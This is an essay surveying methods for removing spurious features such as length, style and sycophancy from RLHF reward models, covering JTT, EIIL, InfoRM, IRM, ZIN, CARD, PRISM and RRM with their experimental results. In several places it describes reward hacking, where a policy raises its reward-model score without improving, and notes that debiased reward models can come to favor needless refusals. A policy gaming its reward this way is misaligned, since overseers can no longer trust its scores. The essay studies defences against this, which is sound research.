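Some qualities people want in a response are easy to detect. If a user writes in Portuguese, the answer should normally be in Portuguese. A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, which can already tell languages apart, so it should learn this preference early and make few mistakes afterward. Those mistakes would occur in unusual cases, such as a translation request or an annotator's misclick.

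Just Train Twice would repeat exactly these cases. Suppose that when only one answer in a pair is in the user's language, that answer wins 98% of the time, and the method repeats the other 2% of these pairs fifty times. The two outcomes then become about equally common, so matching the user's language no longer predicts the choice. EIIL would put the two outcomes in different environments and discard the feature. The same could happen to staying on topic. Neither method can distinguish these easy but genuine features from an easy but suspect one like length.

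Preference labels also contain far more disagreement than labels for photographs of birds. The ordinary reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT got only 61.5% of held-out comparisons right. If it did about as badly on its training data, it would get more than a third of that data wrong. Some of those mistakes would come from relying on length, but many would be on close calls or comparisons that annotators judged carelessly, and giving those extra weight trains a reward model to fit noise.

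### Specification through tuning

These methods have settings that control how biased the first model becomes and how much its mistakes count. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing versions of a model. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, so somebody had to record the background behind each bird. Liu and colleagues then tried choosing the settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels.

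The table gives worst-group accuracy both ways. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color correlates with gender. CVaR DRO is a method that repeatedly shifts weight to the examples with the highest current loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
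| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

All the results without group labels are lower than those of ordinary training with group labels (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA). The collapse makes sense because, if the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data, a model that exploits it will usually score better on average. Choosing by average accuracy therefore favors settings that leave the bias in place.

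A few labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 images still gave 86.9%, though half that number gave only 76.0%. But somebody has to know which attribute to label, and Liu and colleagues say that their method requires the practitioner to be aware of any spurious correlations. Creager and colleagues likewise used worst-group validation accuracy to tune EIIL on a dataset of online comments, where it improved worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. These methods save people from labeling the training data, but someone still has to specify the bias. I think this is a stronger argument than any of the theory against the claim that such methods remove unspecified biases.

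### Tests on preference data

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice or EIIL to preference data, or to test whether simpler reward models are less biased. In the closest experiment, which is older, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model favored the chosen response in each training pair. The longer response was the chosen one in most of the pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence, while most of its confident mistakes were pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. In these datasets, then, the easy feature was length, which is also the feature suspected of being spurious.

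They then trained new reward models on about half the pairs, those with low confidence.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, low-confidence pairs | Correlation of reward with length, all pairs | Correlation of reward with length, low-confidence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 58.8% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Technical forums | 70% | 59.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic dialogue | 80% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

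Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and on two of them most of the dependence on length remained. This counts against dropping easy examples, but is only weak evidence about methods that give extra weight to mistakes. Specifying the bias didn't reliably remove it either. Balancing the data by length almost eliminated the correlation on the forum data, but on the dialogue data it was still 0.62.

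A newer method, from Wang, Donoway and Murfet's *Patterning in Practice* (2026), also reweights preference pairs, but uses the RM-Bench benchmark to choose the weights. RM-Bench includes plainer and more elaborate versions of both correct and incorrect responses. In its Easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard comparisons the incorrect one does. The researchers estimated how extra weight on each of 74,508 training pairs would change a reward model's loss on these comparisons. They then calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones, and retrained it with those weights.

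Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy. The method contains no list of biases, but the benchmark's designers had already decided that length and formatting shouldn't matter. Wang and colleagues also consulted a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, when choosing their settings.

The reweighting damaged a genuine preference too. On safety-related prompts that a model ought to answer, Easy accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Even when both responses had the same style, accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 75.4%. The right response to such a prompt is a full answer and the wrong one is often a brief refusal, so a reward model that learns to discount length can also learn to favor refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which annotators had rejected a short refusal. They then set separate targets for five kinds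 of prompt, which raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points.

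## The case for keeping as little information as possible

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, penalizes information, whereas minimum description length penalizes complicated rules. A model turns each input into a compressed representation and predicts the label from that representation alone. Training rewards every bit that helps predict the label and penalizes every bit kept about the input. This is another generic prior, since it relies on genuine features improving prediction enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping them.

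Responses contain many irrelevant details, such as the number of commas or the opening word, and some of these will match annotators' choices by luck. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, about one in a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no details will agree with at least 55% of the choices. A language model can detect many thousands of such details, so an ordinary reward model has many chance correlations to learn. These correlations take up bits but predict nothing in new data, so penalizing the reward model for each bit it keeps should remove them. A reward model that responds to fewer properties also leaves a policy fewer ways to raise its score without improving.

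### How InfoRM trains a reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied the bottleneck to reward models, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the work. Let X be the text of the responses, Y the annotator's choice, and S the representation. The ideal objective is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

I(S; Y) is the mutual information between the representation S and the choice Y, which is the average number of bits by which S reduces uncertainty about the choice. I(X; S | Y) is the number of bits S holds about the text X beyond what the choice reveals. β is the penalty per bit and is unrelated to the β in the penalty for policy drift.

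Nobody can calculate these quantities for real text, so Miao and colleagues derive a version that a network can train on:

1. Replace I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), the total information that S holds about the text. This is at least as large, because it also includes the bits that predict the choice.
2. Replace I(S; Y) with the average log-probability that a decoder, a small network that reads only S, gives to the recorded choice. Apart from a constant, this can't exceed the true value.
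3. Replace I(X; S) with a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the representation of each response with a fixed normal distribution, and on average it is at least as large as I(X; S).

Each replacement can only lower the objective, so raising the new version raises a guaranteed minimum for the ideal one. Training then maximizes the average over comparisons of

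log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β × [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

The preference term is the ordinary reward-model objective, except that the decoder calculates each score r from a noisy representation. An encoder, which is a language model with an extra layer, gives each response a mean m and a spread v for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. Training then draws the representation at random from those normal distributions. The KL term for a response is

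KL = ½ × sum over coordinates of (m² + v² − 1 − ln v²)

A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. To record a fact about the response, the encoder has to move the mean or shrink the spread, and either change increases the penalty. Training therefore leads the encoder to record a fact only if doing so improves prediction by more than β times that increase.

### What the penalty ranks by

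Suppose that length and tone are independent features. The first response in a pair is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, and equally likely to be the warmer or the cooler one, so recording either feature takes one bit. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of pairs only because of a bias, while the warmer response wins 55% because annotators have a mild but genuine preference for warmth.

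A balanced binary feature that agrees with the choice with probability p carries 1 − H(p) bits about the choice, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That gives 0.119 bits for length and 0.007 for tone. With a penalty of 0.05 bits of prediction per bit kept, length stays because it adds more to prediction than the penalty subtracts, and tone is removed because it adds less. A lower penalty might keep both and a higher one might remove both, but no penalty removes length and keeps tone. The same penalty would give the right result if length were the genuine preference and tone the bias.

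The table adds two more cases. One is a feature, such as dangerous medical advice, that appears in just one of the two responses in only 1% of pairs but always decides the choice when it does. The other is the majority vote of 25 features, each as weak as tone and right or wrong independently of the rest.

| Feature | Bits of prediction | Bits kept | Prediction per bit kept | At a price of 0.05 |
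|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (agrees 70% of the time) | 0.119 | 1 | 0.119 | Stays |
| Tone (agrees 55% of the time) | 0.007 | 1 | 0.007 | Goes |
| Rare but decisive feature | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.110 | Stays |
| Majority of 25 weak features (agrees 69% of the time) | 0.111 | 1 | 0.111 | Stays |

The rare feature predicts barely more than tone overall, but it is kept because it is nearly always absent and so takes little information to encode. Weak features can also be kept as part of a combined score, because the penalty applies to the information in the representation, not to each feature that went into it. This works equally well for 25 weak preferences and 25 weak biases.

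The penalty therefore ranks features by how much they predict per bit, not by whether they are genuine. It works against flukes because they predict nothing in new data, but a bias that most annotators share is predictive. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features of human preference, so a bottleneck would tend to keep that feature.

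More data will not make the bottleneck keep tone. Under minimum description length, the penalty for a rule is fixed, so enough comparisons can justify a subtle rule. The bottleneck instead applies its penalty to every response, so the tradeoff between penalty and accuracy is the same for a thousand comparisons as for a billion. With 40,000 comparisons, a developer could measure tone's 55% to within about half a point and be certain that tone matters, but the bottleneck would still discard it.

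Limited data also weakens the argument about flukes. The penalty limits what the representation contains but not how the encoder computes it. A large enough encoder could memorize the training set and record only whether each response won, which takes very few bits and predicts the training choices perfectly. Miao and colleagues guard against overfitting by training for only one pass through the data. They also cite a theorem that bounds the expected gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. The bound is tighter when the representation holds less information. But the theorem applies only to new data from the same source, where length would predict choices as well as it does in the training data.

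The approximations change how many bits each feature takes to record, but not how the features rank. With InfoRM's normal distributions, recording which response is longer with under 1% errors takes about two bits per pair instead of one. Length then yields about 0.06 bits of information about the preference per bit recorded, which is still above the threshold of 0.05. The encoder can also save bits by recording a feature less accurately. For a balanced binary feature, the yield can't exceed (2p − 1)² bits per bit recorded, whatever the error rate. This limit is 0.16 for length and 0.01 for tone.

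### What the experiments found

In a 2024 simulation, Miao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, and in one version of the data they reversed 25% of those choices at random. As they trained a policy on the ordinary reward model, that model's scores kept rising while the large model's scores fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, with or without the reversed labels. This supports the claim that a bottleneck helps with random errors, but it doesn't test shared biases, because the simulation treated the large model's scores as the truth.

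In the 2025 experiments, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences from two datasets by the AI company Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and then trained policies based on four language models. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the InfoRM policy won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties. In the last two columns, only the opponent was trained with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

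| Language model | Against ordinary reward model, helpfulness | Against ordinary model with drift penalty, helpfulness | Against ordinary model with drift penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5% to 13.9% | 64.4% to 9.9% | 34.9% to 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5% to 8.6% | 70.5% to 9.1% | 37.6% to 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% to 13.4% | 62.1% to 14.7% | 29.7% to 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5% to 20.1% | 63.1% to 12.1% | 25.1% to 27.3% |

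InfoRM won clearly on helpfulness, but on harmlessness the ordinary reward model did about as well once it had the drift penalty. InfoRM also won more often than it lost against four methods that combine several reward models, on every dataset and with every language model.

Benchmark accuracy suggests a smaller effect on style. InfoRM was usually within half a point of the ordinary reward model on held-out data from the training datasets. It gained 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench, a general test, but only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which sets style against correctness in some of its comparisons. If the bottleneck had mainly removed stylistic biases, the larger gains should have been on RM-Bench.

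Miao and colleagues also report that Llama2-7B policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained with the ordinary reward model, and they take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information. Their choice of β makes this plausible. They considered values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and recommend 0.1. At 0.1, the (2p − 1)² limit implies that a balanced binary feature can survive on its own only if it agrees with more than about 66% of choices. Length was a weaker predictor than that in all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, so the bottleneck could well remove it. It would also remove any genuine preference that was equally weak and took as much information to record, and Miao and colleagues didn't test for such losses.

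The choice of β also relies on outside judgment. On helpfulness prompts, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 was highest when β was 0.1. The researchers also checked how many of a policy's responses had representations far from those of the starting model, which they treat as a sign of reward hacking. That share rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1. They advise against setting β much above 0.1, to avoid discarding useful information. GPT-4's opinion of the finished policy therefore helped decide how much information to discard, and any bias it shares with the annotators could survive this tuning.

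*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) provides some outside evidence on one systematic bias, sycophancy. It compares InfoRM with an ordinary reward model and a new method that has an explicit debiasing mechanism. The ordinary model was generally the least accurate of the three on natural examples, particularly at high levels of contamination, so InfoRM seems to offer some protection.

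### A related bet on sparse features

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, assume that a few features should explain each judgment. Their reward model describes a response with 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative, and calculates the reward as

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Here θₖ is how strongly the response activates factor k, and Φₖ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Training treats both as uncertain and maximizes the expected log-probability of the recorded choices minus η times the sum of two KL terms, which pull the activations and weights towards distributions that favor small values. Small activations are meant to keep irrelevant details out of each score, and small weights are meant to switch off factors that mislead across the whole dataset.

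The method does well when data are scarce or noisy. Using Gemma-2B, a small language model, it reached about the same RewardBench accuracy with 1,000 training comparisons as an ordinary reward model did with 20,000. With 40,000 comparisons, its accuracy was 72.5%, against 71.2% for InfoRM and 64.5% for the ordinary model. With a newer Gemma model and 400,000 comparisons, InfoRM did better on RewardBench, at 80.7% against the method's 79.5%.

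The evidence on bias is mixed. Duan and colleagues found that the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, fell from 0.488 with an ordinary reward model to 0.123 with theirs. But accuracy on those comparisons rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still chose the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. On the Easy comparisons, where style favors the correct answer, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. The gap between Easy and Hard grew from 42.8 to 46.6 points, although relying less on style should have narrowed it.

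It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes to the gains. Duan and colleagues set its weight, η, to 0.00001 because that value gave the best average accuracy across four datasets, which also appear in their main results. A weight that small would keep both length and tone in the worked example, although the KL terms in their method cover different quantities. Cutting η to a tenth of that value still gave 72.7% on RewardBench. The gains may come more from the non-negative factors or the random noise in training than from the information penalty.

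Some stylistic features survived. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret some of the most heavily weighted factors. One responded more to numbered steps, bullet lists and subheadings than to factual depth or correctness. Another, with a slightly larger weight, responded to the mishandling of safety questions, such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since no weight can be negative, both factors raise a response's score.

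## The case for keeping only what holds across annotators and settings

We might also recognize a genuine feature by checking whether it relates to people's choices in the same way in every environment and for every annotator. Checking for this property, called invariance, could expose a bias that the information bottleneck would keep because it predicts choices, as long as the bias's relationship to those choices varies across environments or annotators.

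### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They criticize the common practice of shuffling together data from different sources, because it destroys the evidence of which correlations vary between sources.

IRM trains a representation Φ, which extracts features from each example, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction:

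minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimize Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e separately

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition on w restricts Φ to features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Without that condition, this would be ordinary training on pooled data.

In the version of the earlier two-website example where accuracy is genuine, accuracy agrees with the choice 75% of the time on both sites. If a feature agrees with the choice with probability p, the best reward model based on that feature alone scores the response the feature favors ln(p/(1 − p)) points higher. This gap is 1.10 points for accuracy on both sites, but for length it is 1.39 points on site A and 2.20 on site B. No single gap for length is best on both sites, so Φ has to drop length.

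Solving this problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. In the practical version, Φ produces the score itself, and training minimizes

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope measures how quickly the loss in one environment would change if all the scores were scaled slightly up or down. Fitting the pooled data gives length a lead of 1.73 points, which is too large for site A and too small for site B, so the slope is nonzero at both sites. A lead of 1.10 points for accuracy gives a slope of zero at both sites. A model that gives every response the same score also has zero slope, and only the ordinary loss term rules it out.

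### How many environments IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM can need more than the two environments that were enough for the colored digits. The result assumes normally distributed features, a linear relation between the features and the observed data, and unlimited data from each environment. Under mild further conditions, IRM recovers the predictor that uses all the invariant features and no others if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

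A combination of spurious features can look invariant even when each feature's relation to the choice varies across sites. For example, the preferred response might lead by an average of 1 unit of length and 2 units of formatting on site A, and by 2 units of length and 1 of formatting on site B, with both features equally spread out on both sites. The preferred response then leads by 3 units on the sum of the two features on both sites, so a reward for the sum looks invariant. A third site where both leads are 1 unit would reveal the problem, because the lead on the sum there is 2. Each additional spurious feature can require another site. Developers who haven't identified the spurious features can't count them, so they can't tell whether they have enough sites.

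The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all the training data and incurs almost no penalty, yet behaves like an ordinary model in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the spurious correlations reverse there, the predictor is wrong almost every time. They prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. The possibility is still a concern for reward models because policy training can produce responses unlike any in the preference data.

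Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that even on very simple problems, the practical version of IRM can miss the natural invariance and generalize worse than ordinary training. They also found that it is extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

### When genuine features vary

IRM also requires a genuine feature to have the same strength everywhere, which may not be true of human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard preference model assumes one preference mechanism for all annotators, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One refinement multiplies the difference in reward by a number representing the annotator's consistency.

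Suppose two annotators value accuracy equally, but one is twice as consistent as the other. If the less consistent annotator chooses the more accurate response 75% of the time, the more consistent one does so 90% of the time. To best fit these choices, a reward model would have to score the more accurate response 1.10 points higher for the less consistent annotator and 2.20 points higher for the more consistent one. Because these leads differ, IRM would discard accuracy if it treated each annotator as an environment. Estimating consistency first could fix this, but the review notes that a single number per annotator can't capture differences between contexts.

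Some related methods penalize the variance in a model's average loss across environments. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can satisfy this penalty by getting worse in the environments where it was doing well. The researchers wanted a policy to treat a harmful request the same way however the user phrased it. A program could check the answers to multiple-choice versions, but open-ended versions needed a model as judge, which is less reliable. Their method therefore treats performance on the checkable versions as a fixed target and moves only performance on the other versions towards it. They report gains of 12.71% in accuracy across versions of the same task and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar data. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to decide which annotators or settings to trust, which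 again requires human judgment.

### Inferring environments from time and place

Many datasets have no environment labels but do record when or where each example originated. Lin and colleagues, who proved that pooled data alone cannot identify the genuine features, designed a method called ZIN to use this auxiliary information, Z. Its objective is

R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)]

1. A function ρ sorts the examples into K groups, using only Z.
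2. Each group gets its own classifier wₖ, alongside the shared classifier w. The bracket measures how much group k's loss falls when it uses its own classifier.
3. Training adjusts ρ and the group classifiers to make the total as large as possible, while adjusting Φ and w to make it as small as possible.

The first adjustment searches for a division that exposes unstable features, and the second removes them. EIIL also searches for such a division, but it relies on a biased first model and can assign each example to either group individually.

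Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the genuine features when two conditions hold. The proof also makes some technical assumptions, including that the features are already separate. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y once X is known.

- For every possible ρ, H(Y | genuine features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | genuine features). Knowing an example's group adds nothing once the genuine features are known.
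- For every spurious feature, some ρ makes H(Y | feature, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | feature) by at least a fixed amount. In other words, some division shows that the feature is unstable.

Both conditions are also necessary, because ZIN can discard a genuine feature if the first fails and keep a spurious one if the second fails. The first condition fails when ρ can sort examples by label or assign each example freely, so EIIL has no such guarantee.

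For preference data, Z could be the date of each comparison. This might work if annotators' standards stayed the same while newer language models changed how length correlated with quality. But if the developers revised the annotation instructions halfway through, genuine preferences would change with the date, violating the first condition. If length swayed annotators equally throughout, the second condition would fail. Choosing Z therefore requires some knowledge of how the data was produced, though not a list of biases.

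Lin and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice matters. In one, a model had to tell whether people in celebrity photographs were smiling, and smiling correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN did not receive gender labels but could use up to seven other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore eyeglasses.

| Method | Information used to form environments | Worst test accuracy |
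|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 47.6% |
| ZIN | One annotation | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four annotations | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven annotations | 67.3% |
| IRM | Gender | 75.0% |

In another experiment, models learned to classify land cover from satellite data for regions outside Africa and were then tested on Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Ordinary training reached 58.3%, and EIIL reached 64.8%. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse than location because it is informative about land cover itself, which violates the first condition.

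*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) avoids auxiliary data by applying the idea to policy training. The method sorts the policy's outputs into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, then trains the policy to narrow the gap. This can stop a policy from neglecting difficult prompts, but it can't remove a bias from the reward model's scores because it takes those scores as given.

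### Recovering what all annotators share

Ng and colleagues use differences between annotators instead of between environments. Their approach is less strict than IRM because annotators can give a genuine feature different weights, as long as none ignores it.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that every text has n underlying features, Z, and that annotator k rewards it according to

Rₖ = Wₖ × Z(Aₖ) + noise

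Aₖ is the set of features that annotator k responds to, Z(Aₖ) is the values of those features, and Wₖ is a list of weights, so the reward is a weighted sum. If one annotator uses features 1 to 4 and another uses features 3 to 5, they share features 3 and 4. The theorem states that the features shared by all annotators are identifiable as a group, without any measurement of the spurious ones. It makes four further assumptions:

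- The distribution of an annotator's rewards determines its parameters, as it does with normally distributed noise.
- Texts vary enough that no feature is always a fixed weighted sum of the others.
- The annotators' weights vary in as many independent ways as there are features, which takes at least as many annotators as features.
- Annotators who use the same set of features don't all weight them in the same fixed proportions.

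The proof first shows that any model reproducing every annotator's rewards must have learned the true features or linear combinations of them. It then uses sparsity, the assumption that each annotator uses only some features, to rule out the harmful combinations.

Suppose some annotators care about accuracy and length, while others care about accuracy and tone. A model might learn length, tone, and, instead of accuracy, the sum of accuracy and length. It could still describe the first group with two features, the sum and length. But it would need all three to describe the second group, because it would have to subtract length from the sum to recover accuracy. A model limited to two features per annotator therefore couldn't describe both groups this way.

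The proof relies on capping both the number of features for each annotator and the number that all annotators share at their true values. Developers wouldn't know these values, so they would have to estimate them or tune a penalty. The theorem also assumes that researchers can observe each annotator's reward as a number, but preference data contain only choices.

The recovered features may be blends of one another, such as accuracy mixed with clarity. This is harmless here because the blends contain nothing from outside the shared group, and a reward model can separate them again. The theorem can avoid part of the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues described because it doesn't require recovering each feature separately.

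### Biases that everyone shares and values that some people lack

Theorem 2 identifies the features shared by all annotators, which aren't necessarily genuine. Corollary 1 adds two conditions under which the shared features are exactly the genuine ones: every annotator's reward depends on every genuine feature, and no spurious feature affects every annotator's reward.

The table shows how the method would treat four features if the theorem's other assumptions held. The third column gives an imagined developer's view of each feature.

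| Feature | Annotators who respond to it | What the developer intends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | Genuine | Kept |
| Citing sources | Some | Genuine | Discarded |
| Length | All | Spurious | Kept |
| Flattery | Some | Spurious | Discarded |

The method classifies accuracy and flattery correctly because they satisfy the corollary's conditions. It wrongly treats length as genuine, because length violates the second condition, and citing sources as spurious, because that violates the first. The method can't detect either mistake, because the annotators' rewards don't record what the developer intended.

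Recruiting more annotators doesn't solve this, because each new annotator can remove features from the shared set but can't add any. One annotator who is indifferent to length would remove the length bias, which is an advantage of the method. But an annotator who ignores accuracy, or clicks at random, would remove accuracy as well. A practical version would probably keep features that most annotators use, say 90% of them. The developer would then have to decide what share of people must hold a value for it to count.

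Whether the method helps therefore depends on which biases are universal. It is likely to remove idiosyncratic tastes, such as one annotator's fondness for bullet points. It is much less likely to remove a bias that comes from a common limit on human judgment. For example, if nobody has time to check a long answer, everyone may take its length as a sign of care. The average preference for length in a dataset doesn't show whether that bias is universal, since it could come from all the annotators or only some of them.

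### Experiments with a known bias

Ng and colleagues did not test the theorem for unknown biases. All their experiments use a surrogate, a recorded variable that stands in for the spurious attribute, and rely on a separate theorem for that case. Their method, CARD, trains a network to divide the information in a text into two parts. The first may depend on the surrogate, while a penalty pushes the second to be independent of it. The reward model uses only the second part.

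To test sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to some responses to questions in which the user suggests an answer. The phrase appeared mostly in correct responses during training, but they varied this pattern in the test data. To test concept bias, they used shoe reviews in which the positive training examples mentioned color and the negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the test conditions. CRM is an earlier method that adds an invariance penalty to ordinary training.

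| Method | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was the only method to beat random scores on both tests, but discarding the spurious part of its representation may explain only some of its lead. In the concept-bias test, a reward model trained on both parts still had a worst accuracy of 0.55, so it kept most of the improvement over the ordinary model's 0.31. Discarding the spurious part had a clearer effect on a direct measure of concept bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

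### Invariance to features on a list

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, use "invariance" in a different sense. They want the reward to stay the same when someone changes a particular property of a response, such as its length or tone. Their method, PRISM, handles several such properties together, but developers must supply a way to measure each one. For every comparison it minimizes

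−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K)

and it adds λ₂ times the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each listed feature. K measures how similar the two responses are on those features, from near 0 for very different responses to 1 for a perfect match. The K term asks for a larger lead when the responses match, since the listed features can't explain the choice in those pairs. Its effect is small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 and so increases a pair's influence on training by at most about 11%. The correlation penalty probably does more of the work.

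Ye and colleagues measure response length and vocabulary variety with simple rules, and ask GPT-4o to rate responses for formality, sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is a strange choice because the objective, taken literally, penalizes a reward model for giving higher scores to more helpful responses. They acknowledge that their implementation benefits from prior knowledge of specific shortcuts, and that its performance depends on identifying the relevant ones.

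PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But removing the overall correlation with these three named features did not stop style from causing errors. PRISM gave the right answer the higher score in 90.6% of the Easy comparisons but only 46.9% of the Hard ones, where style favors the wrong answer.

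## The case for keeping only what depends on the prompt

A well-written recipe for lentil soup is useless to someone who asked about train times. Several methods build on this observation by assuming, as a generic prior, that quality is a relation between a prompt and a response, so anything that makes a response attractive regardless of the prompt is an artifact. A reader can recognize length, bold type or a cheerful opening, for example, without seeing the prompt. This prior requires neither a list of biases nor environment labels, because every preference dataset contains many different prompts.

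Ordinary training does little to make a reward model use the prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the model can often predict the winner from the responses alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prompts in a leading reward model's training data with random ones. On average, the model still scored the chosen responses higher by about the same margin.

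*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 66.5% with the question included and 66.1% without it. But a worked solution usually reveals the question, and changing the numbers in the question affected the scores more than deleting it, so the scores did depend partly on the question. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) also found some dependence on the prompt. Replacing every prompt with a generic instruction reduced the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

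### How RRM swaps responses

As described earlier, Liu and colleagues separate a prompt-dependent quality signal S from an artifact A in *RRM*. In their causal graph, an arrow from either one to the annotator's choice means that it influences the choice, and the goal is a reward model with no arrow from A. The method has four steps:

1. For each comparison, draw two others at random. This gives the original prompt six candidate responses, two written for it and four written for other prompts.
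2. Form all 15 possible pairs of these responses.
3. Label each pair using the rules below.
4. Train an ordinary reward model, run it on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the label. Train the final model on these and the original comparisons.

| Responses written for the prompt | Label | Pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The annotator's choice | 1 |
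| One | That response wins | 8 |
| Neither | Tie (a 50% chance each) | 6 |

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons and ended with 2.4 million.

Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the original comparisons, roughly as in their data. If a reward model gives longer responses a fixed bonus, 0.41 points fits those comparisons best. The ties pull the bonus towards zero. Before filtering, there are six ties for every original comparison, so if length differs as often in both, the best-fitting bonus is about 0.06 points. The pairs with one on-topic response hardly affect this once the model rewards relevance strongly enough.

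In Proposition 3.2, Liu and colleagues state that training on the enlarged dataset leaves no arrow from the artifact to the choice. Their proof is that such an arrow would contradict the labels on the new pairs. But the researchers wrote the labeling rules to ignore the artifact, and no annotator judged an off-topic pair to be a tie. The added data would therefore impose this independence even if annotators had good reasons for valuing length.

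Imposing independence can also leave some length bias in place, because the original comparisons still favor longer responses. A reward model can fit all 15 pairs by giving the 0.41-point length bonus only to on-topic responses. That bonus depends on the prompt, so it is consistent with the ties. The model can therefore fit the data either by dropping the length bias or by restricting it to relevant answers.

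### What RRM achieved

RRM removed much of the length bias. With the language model Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons (51.54% to 65.57%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%.

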